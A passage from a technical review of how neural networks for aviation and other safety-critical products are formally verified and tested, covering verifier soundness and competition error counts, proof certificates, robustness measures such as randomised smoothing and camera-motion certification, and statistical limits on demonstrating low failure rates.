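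### Verifying the program itself

Verifiers usually read the network from an ONNX file, which describes the layers but not how a computer should compute them. Cordeiro and colleagues note that ONNX has no formal semantics. Its documentation defines convolution, the central operation in most image networks, in one sentence that amounts to "takes an input and a filter, and computes the output". A working group is drafting a stricter profile of ONNX for safety-related systems.

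A developer could avoid the file format by verifying the C code that the product runs. General software verifiers already model floating-point arithmetic and memory, and engineers use them on industrial code. To test whether these tools can handle neural networks, Manino and colleagues wrote 912 small C programs, from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right verdict for each program in advance, either because they had built it in or because they had tried every possible input. Trying every input is feasible for a function of one 32-bit number, which has only about 4.3 billion possible values.

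Eight leading tools were tested with the settings their developers had chosen for the 2024 software verification competition. On average, a tool gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest, so about one in five verdicts was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Many also lacked full support for standard functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, but supplying the code for them barely helped.

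These tools are not ready to be used to approve a network, although they may improve quickly once their developers have suitable problems to work on. Most tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared. The software competition has included the current version since its 2026 edition.

Splitting the work is more practical for now. A network verifier proves that the property holds with some margin, and a separate argument, based partly on conventional review and testing of the code, shows that any error the code introduces stays within that margin.

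### How often verifiers are wrong

A verifier is a large program and can contain ordinary bugs. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results for the main track of the 2026 competition:

| Tool | Correct answers | Incorrect, or counterexample missing |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
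| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The right-hand column combines two kinds of error. A false proof could put a dangerous network into service, while a false alarm, where the tool reports a violation without a valid counterexample, mostly wastes time. Agate, an early prototype by one developer, had a last-minute bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples, which probably explains most of its 955 errors. The published counts don't separate the two kinds, so readers can't use them to rank the tools by danger.

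Even a clean record is weaker evidence of soundness than it seems, because nobody knows the right answer to most problems and the organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs, searches around the extremes and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results unsound, yet the organisers counted 204 of its "proofs" as correct, and the tool had only two incorrect results.

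Two benchmarks test soundness more directly. SoundnessBench contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard searches have trouble finding. SAT ReLU consists of networks built from 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, so the correct verdicts are known. The organisers plan to explore using such known answers as ground truth in future editions.

They also changed how they check counterexamples. In earlier years a counterexample could violate the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, the network from the worked examples, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), satisfies y ≤ 2 when both inputs are between −1 and 1. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, x₁ = 1.00005 and x₂ = 0 would pass as a counterexample, because y is then 2.0001.

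In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was valid and could show that another tool's proof was false. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got full points, but its answer could not count against another tool's proof.

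This is a fair compromise for a competition. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how the reference software rounds. A manufacturer can do better by running each counterexample on the product's own computer.

### Proofs that another program can check

In proof production, the verifier writes out a certificate, and a much simpler program, the checker, confirms it. The aim is to make a claim that no counterexample exists almost as easy to check as a counterexample.

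For the property y ≤ 2.5 on the same network, branch and bound closed three cases. In the case where both sums are positive, y equals 2x₁, so a counterexample would have to satisfy:

2x₁ > 2.5 and x₁ ≤ 1

Doubling the second condition gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, which contradicts the first. The certificate for this case is the pair of multipliers, 1 and 2. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. A full certificate contains the tree of splits, a set of multipliers for each closed case, and the lemmas the verifier deduced along the way (for instance, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, so is its input). The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that each set of multipliers gives a contradiction.

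The checker doesn't search, so it can be short and use exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check one set of multipliers grows only in proportion to the size of the constraints and fractions. If a bug or rounding error in the verifier produces an invalid certificate, the checker rejects it.

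The certificates can be enormous. A proof-producing version of Marabou stores every lemma as soon as it deduces it, and many turn out to be unnecessary. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) work backwards from each contradiction, keep the lemmas used to derive it and delete the rest. The table shows the effect on 180 ACAS Xu problems, each with a limit of five hours and 16 GB of memory. The averages cover only the problems that every version solved.

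| | Original | Unused lemmas deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Average proof size (sets of multipliers) | 302,021 | 59,231 |
| Average time to verify | 266 s | 300 s |
| Average time to check the proof | 66 s | 9 s |
| Problems solved | 123 | 151 |
| Ran out of memory | 57 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 0 | 29 |

A refined version also removes lemmas that are used to derive a contradiction but aren't necessary for it. Across six benchmarks, it made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer, according to Isac and colleagues' summary.

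Producing certificates still greatly reduces a verifier's performance. Three competition tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in under two minutes each. They produced no certificates, however, and at least some of them used graphics processors, whereas Marabou ran on a single ordinary processor. Isac and colleagues tested their verifier on every competition benchmark where it ran reasonably well, and all of those benchmarks use small networks.

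Two lines of work could narrow the gap. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) splits a proof into two parts, one showing that the property holds for a simplified network and the other that the simplified network covers everything the original can do. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) points out that modern verifiers already compute the numbers that a certificate needs. This approach seems especially promising for α,β-CROWN, whose slopes and multipliers give a valid bound whatever their values. The verifier could export them for each closed case, and a checker could recompute the bound exactly.

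The proof checker needs assurance too. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, so it shares a weakness with the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first formally verified checker for neural network proofs, and calls direct verification of a mature verifier "close to infeasible".

That judgement may already be dated. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, proved that the part of one verifier that divides up the inputs is correct and always finishes. Their proof covers a model of the algorithm, and they combined it with automated testing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source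 libraries. Security properties are narrower than the correctness of a verifier's mathematics, but AI has made such proofs easier to produce.

### Can an AI-written verifier be trusted?

Researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. They describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI writes from plain-language instructions and that people review little or not at all. Vibecheck combines most of the established methods, including adjustable slopes, MILP and a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors.

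Vibecheck's excellent record is only weak evidence that it is sound. It could have issued a false proof only for a false property, and it found counterexamples to most of those itself. α,β-CROWN found 21 more counterexamples than Vibecheck did, so there were about 21 false properties, perhaps somewhat more, on which a wrong proof by Vibecheck would have been exposed. It wrongly proved none of them. But if it wrongly proved one in 20 hard false properties, it would have about a one in three chance of making no mistakes on 21 of them.

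The same argument applies to verifiers that people wrote, and the incorrect results in the table suggest that human authorship is not much of a guarantee. Regulators already address this problem through tool qualification, in which a developer shows that a tool can be trusted for the certification credit claimed from it. DO-178C requires qualification when a tool replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The companion standard, DO-330, has five levels. A tool that could at worst overlook an error needs only the lowest, which mainly requires tests showing that the tool does what its users need. If the applicant also relies on the tool's results to skip other work on software at level A or B, the tool moves up one level and needs evidence about how its developers specified and built it.

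For AI-written tools, that second kind of evidence would be the hardest to provide. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) argues that unguided vibe coding is unsuitable under DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 because the code lacks traceable evidence of correct behaviour. The argument concerns software inside the product, but much the same objection would apply to a verifier written this way if it had to meet the higher level.

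If the verifier produces a certificate for each proof and a qualified checker validates every one, that confirms the verifier's output. Under the DO-178C rule, the verifier itself should then need no qualification, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The coming aviation standard for machine learning would have to allow this reasoning, but the principle is old.

Until fast verifiers produce certificates, the best substitute is a much harder test, in which an independent body plants well-hidden counterexamples in realistic networks that the tool's developers have never seen. Each planted counterexample makes a property false. A verifier would have to check about 3,000 of these false properties without wrongly proving any to show, with 95% confidence, that it wrongly proves fewer than one in 1,000 of them. Agreement between two verifiers would add some confidence, but less than it appears to,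 because many tools share methods and even code libraries.

As Isac and colleagues point out, a certificate still describes the ideal network, so it doesn't account for rounding error. The result most likely to change practice would combine a certificate with a rounding analysis for one real product. For a network like those in ACAS Xu, this would require a limit on the rounding error of the exact code on the exact processor, a proof whose margin exceeds that limit, and a certificate that a verified checker accepts. Each of these exists in some form, and a network with five inputs and 300 neurons is small enough to try combining them.

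## Which robustness measures say something about safety?

Most properties that verifiers have proved for image networks concern local robustness, which means the network's answer stays the same for every image within a given distance of one example. A safety engineer needs to know whether a network with a better robustness score will cause fewer accidents. That depends on which image changes the score covers and how closely they resemble the changes that occur in service.

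### Five measures

Researchers usually measure the distance between two images as either the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value in the image, or the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image files normally store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so within an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255, every value can change by up to two levels, which most people would not notice.

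Five measures are in common use:

- *Adversarial accuracy*: the share of test examples that the network still classifies correctly after a named attack has tried to change the answer within a stated distance.
- *Minimal adversarial distance*: the size of the smallest change that alters the answer for a given example.
- *Certified accuracy*: the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves locally robust at a stated distance.
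- *Probabilistic robustness*: the share of an example's neighbourhood that the network misclassifies, given a stated distribution of random changes.
- *Corruption accuracy*: the accuracy on test images to which a program has added simulated fog, snow, blur or noise.

The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), resembles training, except that it adjusts the image instead of the weights. It takes small steps in the direction that raises the network's error and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted distance. A failed attack proves little. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out, it shows only that this attack found nothing, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. Adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and certified accuracy is a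 lower limit:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy

Worst-case and probabilistic measures can give very different results. For example, a classifier might add up 3,072 image values (scaled to run from 0 to 1), half with a weight of +1 and half with −1, and answer "runway" if the total is above 0. Suppose the total for one image is 1.5. An attacker can bring it to 0 by moving each value 1.5/3,072 in the worst direction. That is about an eighth of a brightness level (1/255), so the classifier is far from robust to changes of 2/255. But if every value changes at random by up to two levels, the changes mostly cancel. The total then varies with a standard deviation of only 0.25, and the answer flips about once in a billion tries. Which result matters depends on whether the changes come from an attacker or from sensor noise.

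### What certified accuracy costs

Certified accuracy is low unless developers train for it. Ladner and colleagues list six networks trained with a method called MTL-IBP, which minimises a mixture of two errors:

(1 − c) × error on an attacked image + c × worst error that interval bounds allow

A larger c makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate. The results below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

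| Data set and ℓ∞ distance | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Proof attempts that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
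| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts, or about 5%, and those attempts alone took about 35 days of computing.

Certified networks are much less accurate. Ordinary training produces networks that misclassify fewer than 5% of CIFAR-10 images, but the normal network certified at 2/255 misclassifies about one unaltered image in six, and at 8/255 it misclassifies 43%. Even eight levels is a small change, since a slightly longer exposure could easily brighten a whole picture by more.

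Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. At 2/255 the wide network appears less robust than the normal one, but more of its proof attempts timed out. If every timed-out attempt on both networks had succeeded, the wide network would have reached 74.6% and the normal one 72.6%, so the wide network may be more robust. A developer who chooses the network with the higher certified accuracy therefore gets better evidence, but not necessarily a safer network.

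### Randomised smoothing

In randomised smoothing, the developer builds a new classifier, g, around any classifier f without analysing the network. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer.

Cohen and colleagues proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing g's answer. If f gives the top answer for a noisy copy with probability at least p_A, and any other answer with probability at most p_B, the answer is safe within an ℓ2 distance of

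R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With only two classes, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and f gets 99% of the noisy copies right, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image. In the worst case, all of f's errors lie beyond a flat boundary 1.16 away from the centre. An attacker who moves the image a distance of 1.0 towards that boundary moves the cloud with it, but f still gets about 63% of the copies right, so the vote does not change. It can flip only when the centre reaches the boundary. Cohen and colleagues proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger distance.

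The developer has to estimate p_A by sampling. If f gives the same answer for all of 1,000 noisy copies, p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for two classes. If it did so for 100,000 copies, the radius would rise only to 1.91.

The method works for networks of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

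| ℓ2 radius | σ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

With a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel value by the full 255 levels, 1,000 values by 8 levels each, or all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by about two-thirds of a level each.

The guarantee applies to g, so the product has to run f many times for every camera frame. It also holds only with the chosen level of confidence. These drawbacks might be acceptable, but smoothing does not make the certified changes more realistic, because they are still small changes to pixels.

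### From pixels to camera movements

When a camera shifts sideways by one pixel, pixel values along the edge of a dark object can change by 200 levels, although the scene is the same. A limit on pixel changes loose enough to allow that image would also allow many images that no camera could take.

The MetaRoom benchmark therefore defines image changes by camera movement. It uses a dense three-dimensional map of indoor scenes to compute what a camera would see as it moved along one axis or turned about another. It records the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, and the network must give the right label, out of 20, for every image within those ranges. The certified movements are only about 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. If the 56-pixel-wide images cover 60 degrees, such a rotation shifts the picture by about one four-thousandth of a pixel.

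Giving each pixel its own range of values works badly for larger movements. As an edge moves across the image, many pixels go from dark to light, and the verifier has to allow every combination of their values, including combinations that the movement never produces.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, keep the pixels linked. Their team comes from Joby Aviation, which is developing electric air taxis, and the verification company Safe Intelligence. When a camera is pointed at a flat surface such as a runway, geometry gives an exact formula for how the picture changes as the camera moves, so each pixel's value is a known function of the movement. Their program samples this function, fits straight lines above and below it, and shifts the lines outwards until they are guaranteed to bound the function between the samples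 too. Because the limits on all the pixels depend on the same movement, the verifier considers far fewer combinations of pixel values that could never occur together.

They applied the method to a network that tells pilots whether the runway is visible, to help them decide whether to continue landing. They could certify only 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of one degree. Some of the remaining images may be safe, because the lines still allow slightly more than the true pixel values. The developers also had not trained the network for robustness. The 10-centimetre shift is 10,000 times the movement in MetaRoom, but an aircraft on approach moves much further than 10 centimetres between frames.

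Durand and colleagues also tested image classifiers from the verification competition, including some trained to resist PGD attacks. On CIFAR-10, they certified 69% of 100 images when the camera rolled by up to 5 degrees, which rotates the picture, but 7% for a 5-degree turn to the side. For traffic signs, they certified none under any of six kinds of movement, though many of these attempts timed out. Resistance to pixel attacks is therefore weak evidence of how these networks handle a change of viewpoint.

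The new method assumes that nothing moves in front of the scene, that the lens is known precisely, and that the scene is flat unless the camera only rotates. It also doesn't vary the light or weather.

### Learning a shift from data

No simple formula turns a clear photograph into a foggy one. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, instead train a second network, a generator G, on pairs of clear and altered images. It takes a clear image x and a short list of numbers z, called a code, and produces an altered version of x. Changing z changes how the fog looks. The verifier then treats the generator and the classifier f as a single network and tries to prove:

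for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ, f(G(x, z)) is the correct label

Here z is measured from the image's average code, in units of its usual spread. The table shows how many of 100 images correctly classified by the network were certified, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. MNIST consists of handwritten digits.

| Learned shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 99 | 94 |
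| Fog (CIFAR-10) | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Brightness (MNIST) | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Rotation (MNIST) | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear, or slanting (MNIST) | 76 | 4 | 0 |

As in the taxiway benchmark, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates an earlier theoretical result that offers some reassurance about how closely these match real ones. If training has gone well enough, with high probability every real altered image has a code of length at most *a* for which the generator's output is within distance *b* of that image.

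The proof carries over to real fog only if two further conditions hold. First, δ must be at least a, so that the proof covers the code. Second, the classifier must give the same answer for everything within b of each generated image, because the real image may be anywhere within that distance. The query above does not check the second condition, although a developer could add it. The theory also assumes that the training pairs represent the fog met in service. If they contain no thick fog, the generator may never produce any, and the proof would leave it out without warning.

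δ also has no physical meaning. Wu and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 classifier with two fog generators. The largest δ they could certify averaged 0.287 with one generator and 0.194 with the other. An aviation authority can require a system to work at a visibility of 550 metres, but a requirement of "δ = 0.2" would mean something different for each generator.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may not match reality, and they suggest having people inspect its images and the counterexamples. They also note that collecting the pairs may be expensive, for instance when it means photographing the same street at different times of day. Even a perfect generator covers only the shifts that its developers thought to model.

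### Do the scores predict performance in real conditions?

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most direct tests of whether simulated corruptions can stand in for real ones. The study covered more than 20 networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of photographs taken in ordinary weather in Germany and neighbouring countries. The researchers measured each network's accuracy on Cityscapes images with 15 kinds of simulated corruption, at the middle of five severity levels, and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. They scored accuracy as the overlap between the predicted and true areas, averaged over the kinds of object.

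| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions can reliably replace real ones when comparing networks, though not for every type of corruption. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, treats even the weak correlations as support for simulating conditions instead of collecting real images.

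That conclusion is too strong to serve as safety evidence. With about two dozen networks, a correlation of 0.349 is hard to distinguish from zero. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, which suggests that the scores partly reflect how good each network is in general. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report how much the corruption score improves predictions based on ordinary accuracy alone. The poor result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

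Even a high correlation only helps rank networks. The best of 20 networks could still miss one pedestrian in ten in real fog.

Some evidence suggests that robustness to pixel attacks carries over to other changes, but only weakly. Wu and colleagues trained the same digit classifier in four ways and tested it on slanted digits from their generator. Accuracy was 71.6% with ordinary training, 79.5% with PGD training, which prepares the classifier for pixel attacks, and 96.5% with a method that used the expected kind of slant. That method's gain over ordinary training was about three times as large as the gain from PGD training.

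In the same experiment, a fourth method, IRM, had nearly the same accuracy on slanted digits as PGD training, but its certified share at δ = 0.1 was 37.0%, compared with 73.8% for PGD training. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy on altered images is a poor guide to robustness. That is plausible, though PGD training may also have produced a network that is easier to verify.

All this evidence comes from test images. No published study appears to have tracked networks in industrial products to check whether those with better robustness scores fail less often in service. Until one does, developers should use robustness scores to find weaknesses, not to predict safety.

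### Worst cases or probabilities?

Worst-case measures are most clearly justified for security. An attacker looks for the rare inputs that make the network fail, so their rarity offers no protection. The usual objection is that an attacker who can alter every pixel inside an aircraft already has access to its computers and could probably do more damage in other ways. The National Academies have doubts about pixel-level robustness in general but consider it useful against malicious threats.

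Worst-case measures are also useful when there is no attacker, as part of the evidence Collins Aerospace wants that a network has no unintended functions. A proof needs no assumption about how often each input occurs, and it holds for every input in the region it covers. But local proofs don't cover the space between examples, and a single failure inside one of these regions may be too improbable to matter.

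Supporters of probabilistic measures start from how industry sets safety targets. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that an authority should first fix an acceptable failure probability and a range of input changes. A developer would then use a statistical method, RoMA, to show that the network meets the target. RoMA makes random changes to an input and, for each change, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to these values, after transforming them if necessary, and calculates how often the confidence would cross a failure threshold.

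RoMA needs no access to the network's weights. On ACAS Xu networks, its results were within 1% of the exact failure probabilities and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but if 1% means one percentage point, RoMA cannot distinguish a network that never fails from one that fails once in 200 tries.

Assuming a normal distribution is also risky when the target is low. Suppose the confidence in a wrong answer averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a failure occurs at 0.5. That threshold is eight standard deviations above the average, so the calculated failure probability is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. No sample of practical size contains values that far out, so a test of the fit cannot show whether the curve is accurate in that range. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold, and they exclude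 malicious attacks from the method's scope.

The comparison with aviation is also weaker than it looks, because aviation engineers do not assign failure rates to software. A network's errors aren't random the way part failures are. If it misreads a certain runway in low sun, every aircraft with the same network may misread it every evening.

Probabilities are more useful when they describe conditions that people can observe. The National Academies suggest dividing a task into scenarios and stating the harm that an error could do in each. The risk is then:

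risk = sum over scenarios of (how often it occurs × error rate × harm)

Suppose 99% of landings are in clear weather, where a runway detector errs once in 1,000 landings and the pilot easily notices, so each error is given a harm of 1. The other 1% are in fog, where the detector errs once in 20 landings and each error has a harm of 20. The overall error rate is only 0.15%, but fog accounts for 91% of the risk. At an airport where 3% of landings are in fog, the risk nearly triples.

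This weighting can mislead if the frequencies or harms are wrong. The National Academies' answer is to keep the risk below the limit across a range of possible frequencies. The most promising way to combine the two approaches seems to be for developers to use proofs for small changes within a scenario, such as camera vibration, and to use frequencies and harms to weigh scenarios against each other.

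### What a validated measure would need

First of all, a useful measure needs physical units. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a test framework for systems that locate a robot from its camera images, shows how this can work for motion blur. The user enters the vehicle's speed s in km/h and the exposure time e in milliseconds, and the program calculates how far the camera moves while the shutter is open:

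distance = (s/3.6) × (e/1,000) metres

At 100 km/h with an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the camera moves 28 centimetres. The program calculates the blur in each part of the picture from the distance to the object there. It assumes that the camera moves straight ahead and nothing else in the scene moves, but an engineer can compare its settings directly with the ODD, which is impossible for "severity 3" or δ = 0.2.

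The measure must also count the errors that affect safety. Average overlap distinguishes a slightly misplaced kerb from a missing pedestrian only by the size of the error. For a runway detector, the measure might be the share of approaches on which the detector reports a runway in the wrong place for longer than the pilot or another system needs to react.

Finally, the measure has to give predictions that could turn out wrong. Researchers could train 30 networks for the same function in different ways, score them on simulated fog, low sun and vibration, and publish a predicted error rate for each network in each condition. Another team would then record real approaches in those conditions, at airports none of the networks had seen. The score would have to predict the dangerous errors in each condition separately, and better than ordinary accuracy alone does. A measure that passed could replace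 some flight tests in fog, but developers would have to repeat the comparison for a new camera, because a different lens or sensor may change how well the simulation matches reality.

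## How low a failure rate can testing establish?

Suppose testers run a network on n independent inputs and it never fails. If each input has the same probability p of causing a failure, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that fits the result reasonably well, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p = 3/n. This result is called the *rule of three*. If a network passes n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below 3/n, because a network with a higher failure probability would pass all n tests less than one time in 20. For 99% confidence the limit is 4.6/n, and if one of the n tests fails, the 95% limit rises to 4.7/n.

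The table applies the rule to some typical targets. The fleet has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Claim | Clean tests needed | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands | 3 weeks at one simulated demand a minute |
| Below 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | 300,000 hours | 5 weeks for the fleet |
| Below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | 30 million hours | 10 years for the fleet |
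| Below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 3 billion hours | 1,000 years for the fleet, or 340,000 years for one aircraft that never lands |

The same argument applies to ordinary software, and two teams made it in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Testers running 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

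Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, if an assessor has no other evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Assessors of neural networks lack much of the other evidence available for conventional software, so their argument depends more on testing.

The limit is less severe for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 months of testing would reach the region of 10⁻⁹ per mission. They set such systems aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. But an emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant may act less than once a year, and its strictest integrity level requires a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand. Littlewood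 and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit for all software. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the scoring method can be trusted.

### What can go wrong with a clean test

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and resemble actual use, that nobody used them to choose the network, and that the scoring is correct. Tests of perception networks often break all four assumptions.

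Video is the clearest case of dependence. If a network misses a runway in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, a thirtieth of a second later. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The probability of n clean tests is then:

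(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

If p = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.99, failures come in runs of 100 frames on average. The network would then get through 30,000 independent tests without a failure only 5% of the time, but it would get through 30,000 successive frames 97% of the time, and those frames amount to less than 17 minutes of video. Testers would need about 3 million frames, or 28 hours, to learn as much as from 30,000 independent tests. Even that may be too few, because low sun can affect every frame of an approach and every approach that evening. Counting whole approaches, at different airports and on different days, is much safer than counting frames.

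Dependence can also make a longer test less convincing. Salako and Zhao model an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated, and who always takes the most pessimistic view consistent with that doubt. As the system passes more tests without a failure, this assessor's confidence that p is below 10⁻⁴ rises, then falls towards zero. A system with p just above 10⁻⁴ and perfectly correlated results would pass a million tests with probability 0.9999, whereas a better system, with p = 10⁻⁵ and independent results, would pass them with probability 0.00005. A very long run without failures can therefore suggest that the tests were all easy or that the scoring missed the failures.

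This is a worst case. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives an example in which the assessor of a nuclear protection system is 70% confident before testing that it contains no faults. With that much prior confidence, tests without failures can never undermine the claim. Such confidence can be justified for very simple software, but not for a camera network that is known to misclassify some of its test images.

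Reusing a test set also weakens the evidence. Suppose a team trains 20 networks, each with a true failure probability of one in 1,000, and tests them all on the same 3,000 images. Each network has a 5% chance of passing without a failure. If they fail independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the team will naturally pick that one. Testing with 6,000 images would bring this chance back below 5%, but only if the 20 networks include every candidate, even those the team abandoned early.

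Wrong labels can make correct answers look like failures, but people can find these cases by rechecking every image on which the network and the label disagree. This recheck misses images on which both make the same error. If the scoring detects only a share c of the real failures, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(cn). If labelling errors are random, c may be close to 1, but a tired labeller is likely to miss the same half-hidden pedestrian as the network, which lowers c.

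The measured failure rate also depends on the mix of test cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs would report 94% accuracy, and one with the numbers reversed would report 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the classifier's accuracy would be 90.7%. For driverless trains, Wiesbrock proposes describing the operational design domain as a set of categories (track type, signals, weather and so on), each with an estimated frequency, plus rules for how they depend on one another. A program turns these into one joint distribution, which testers can use to draw cases or reweight old results.

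Reweighting gives the right average, but it doesn't make up for having too few tests in some conditions. Suppose a system completes 30,000 test landings without a failure, and fog makes up 1% of those landings but 10% of landings in service. The test contains only 300 foggy landings, so the failure probability in fog could be as high as 1%. Fog alone could then contribute 10⁻³ to the overall failure probability, ten times the limit that the whole test seemed to establish.

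### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian methods let an assessor count evidence from before the test. The assessor states how likely each value of p is (the prior), and then updates these probabilities with the results. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, the probability that the next m demands succeed after k successes is:

(k + 1)/(k + m + 1)

After 4,602 clean demands, the assessor can be 99% sure of the next 46.

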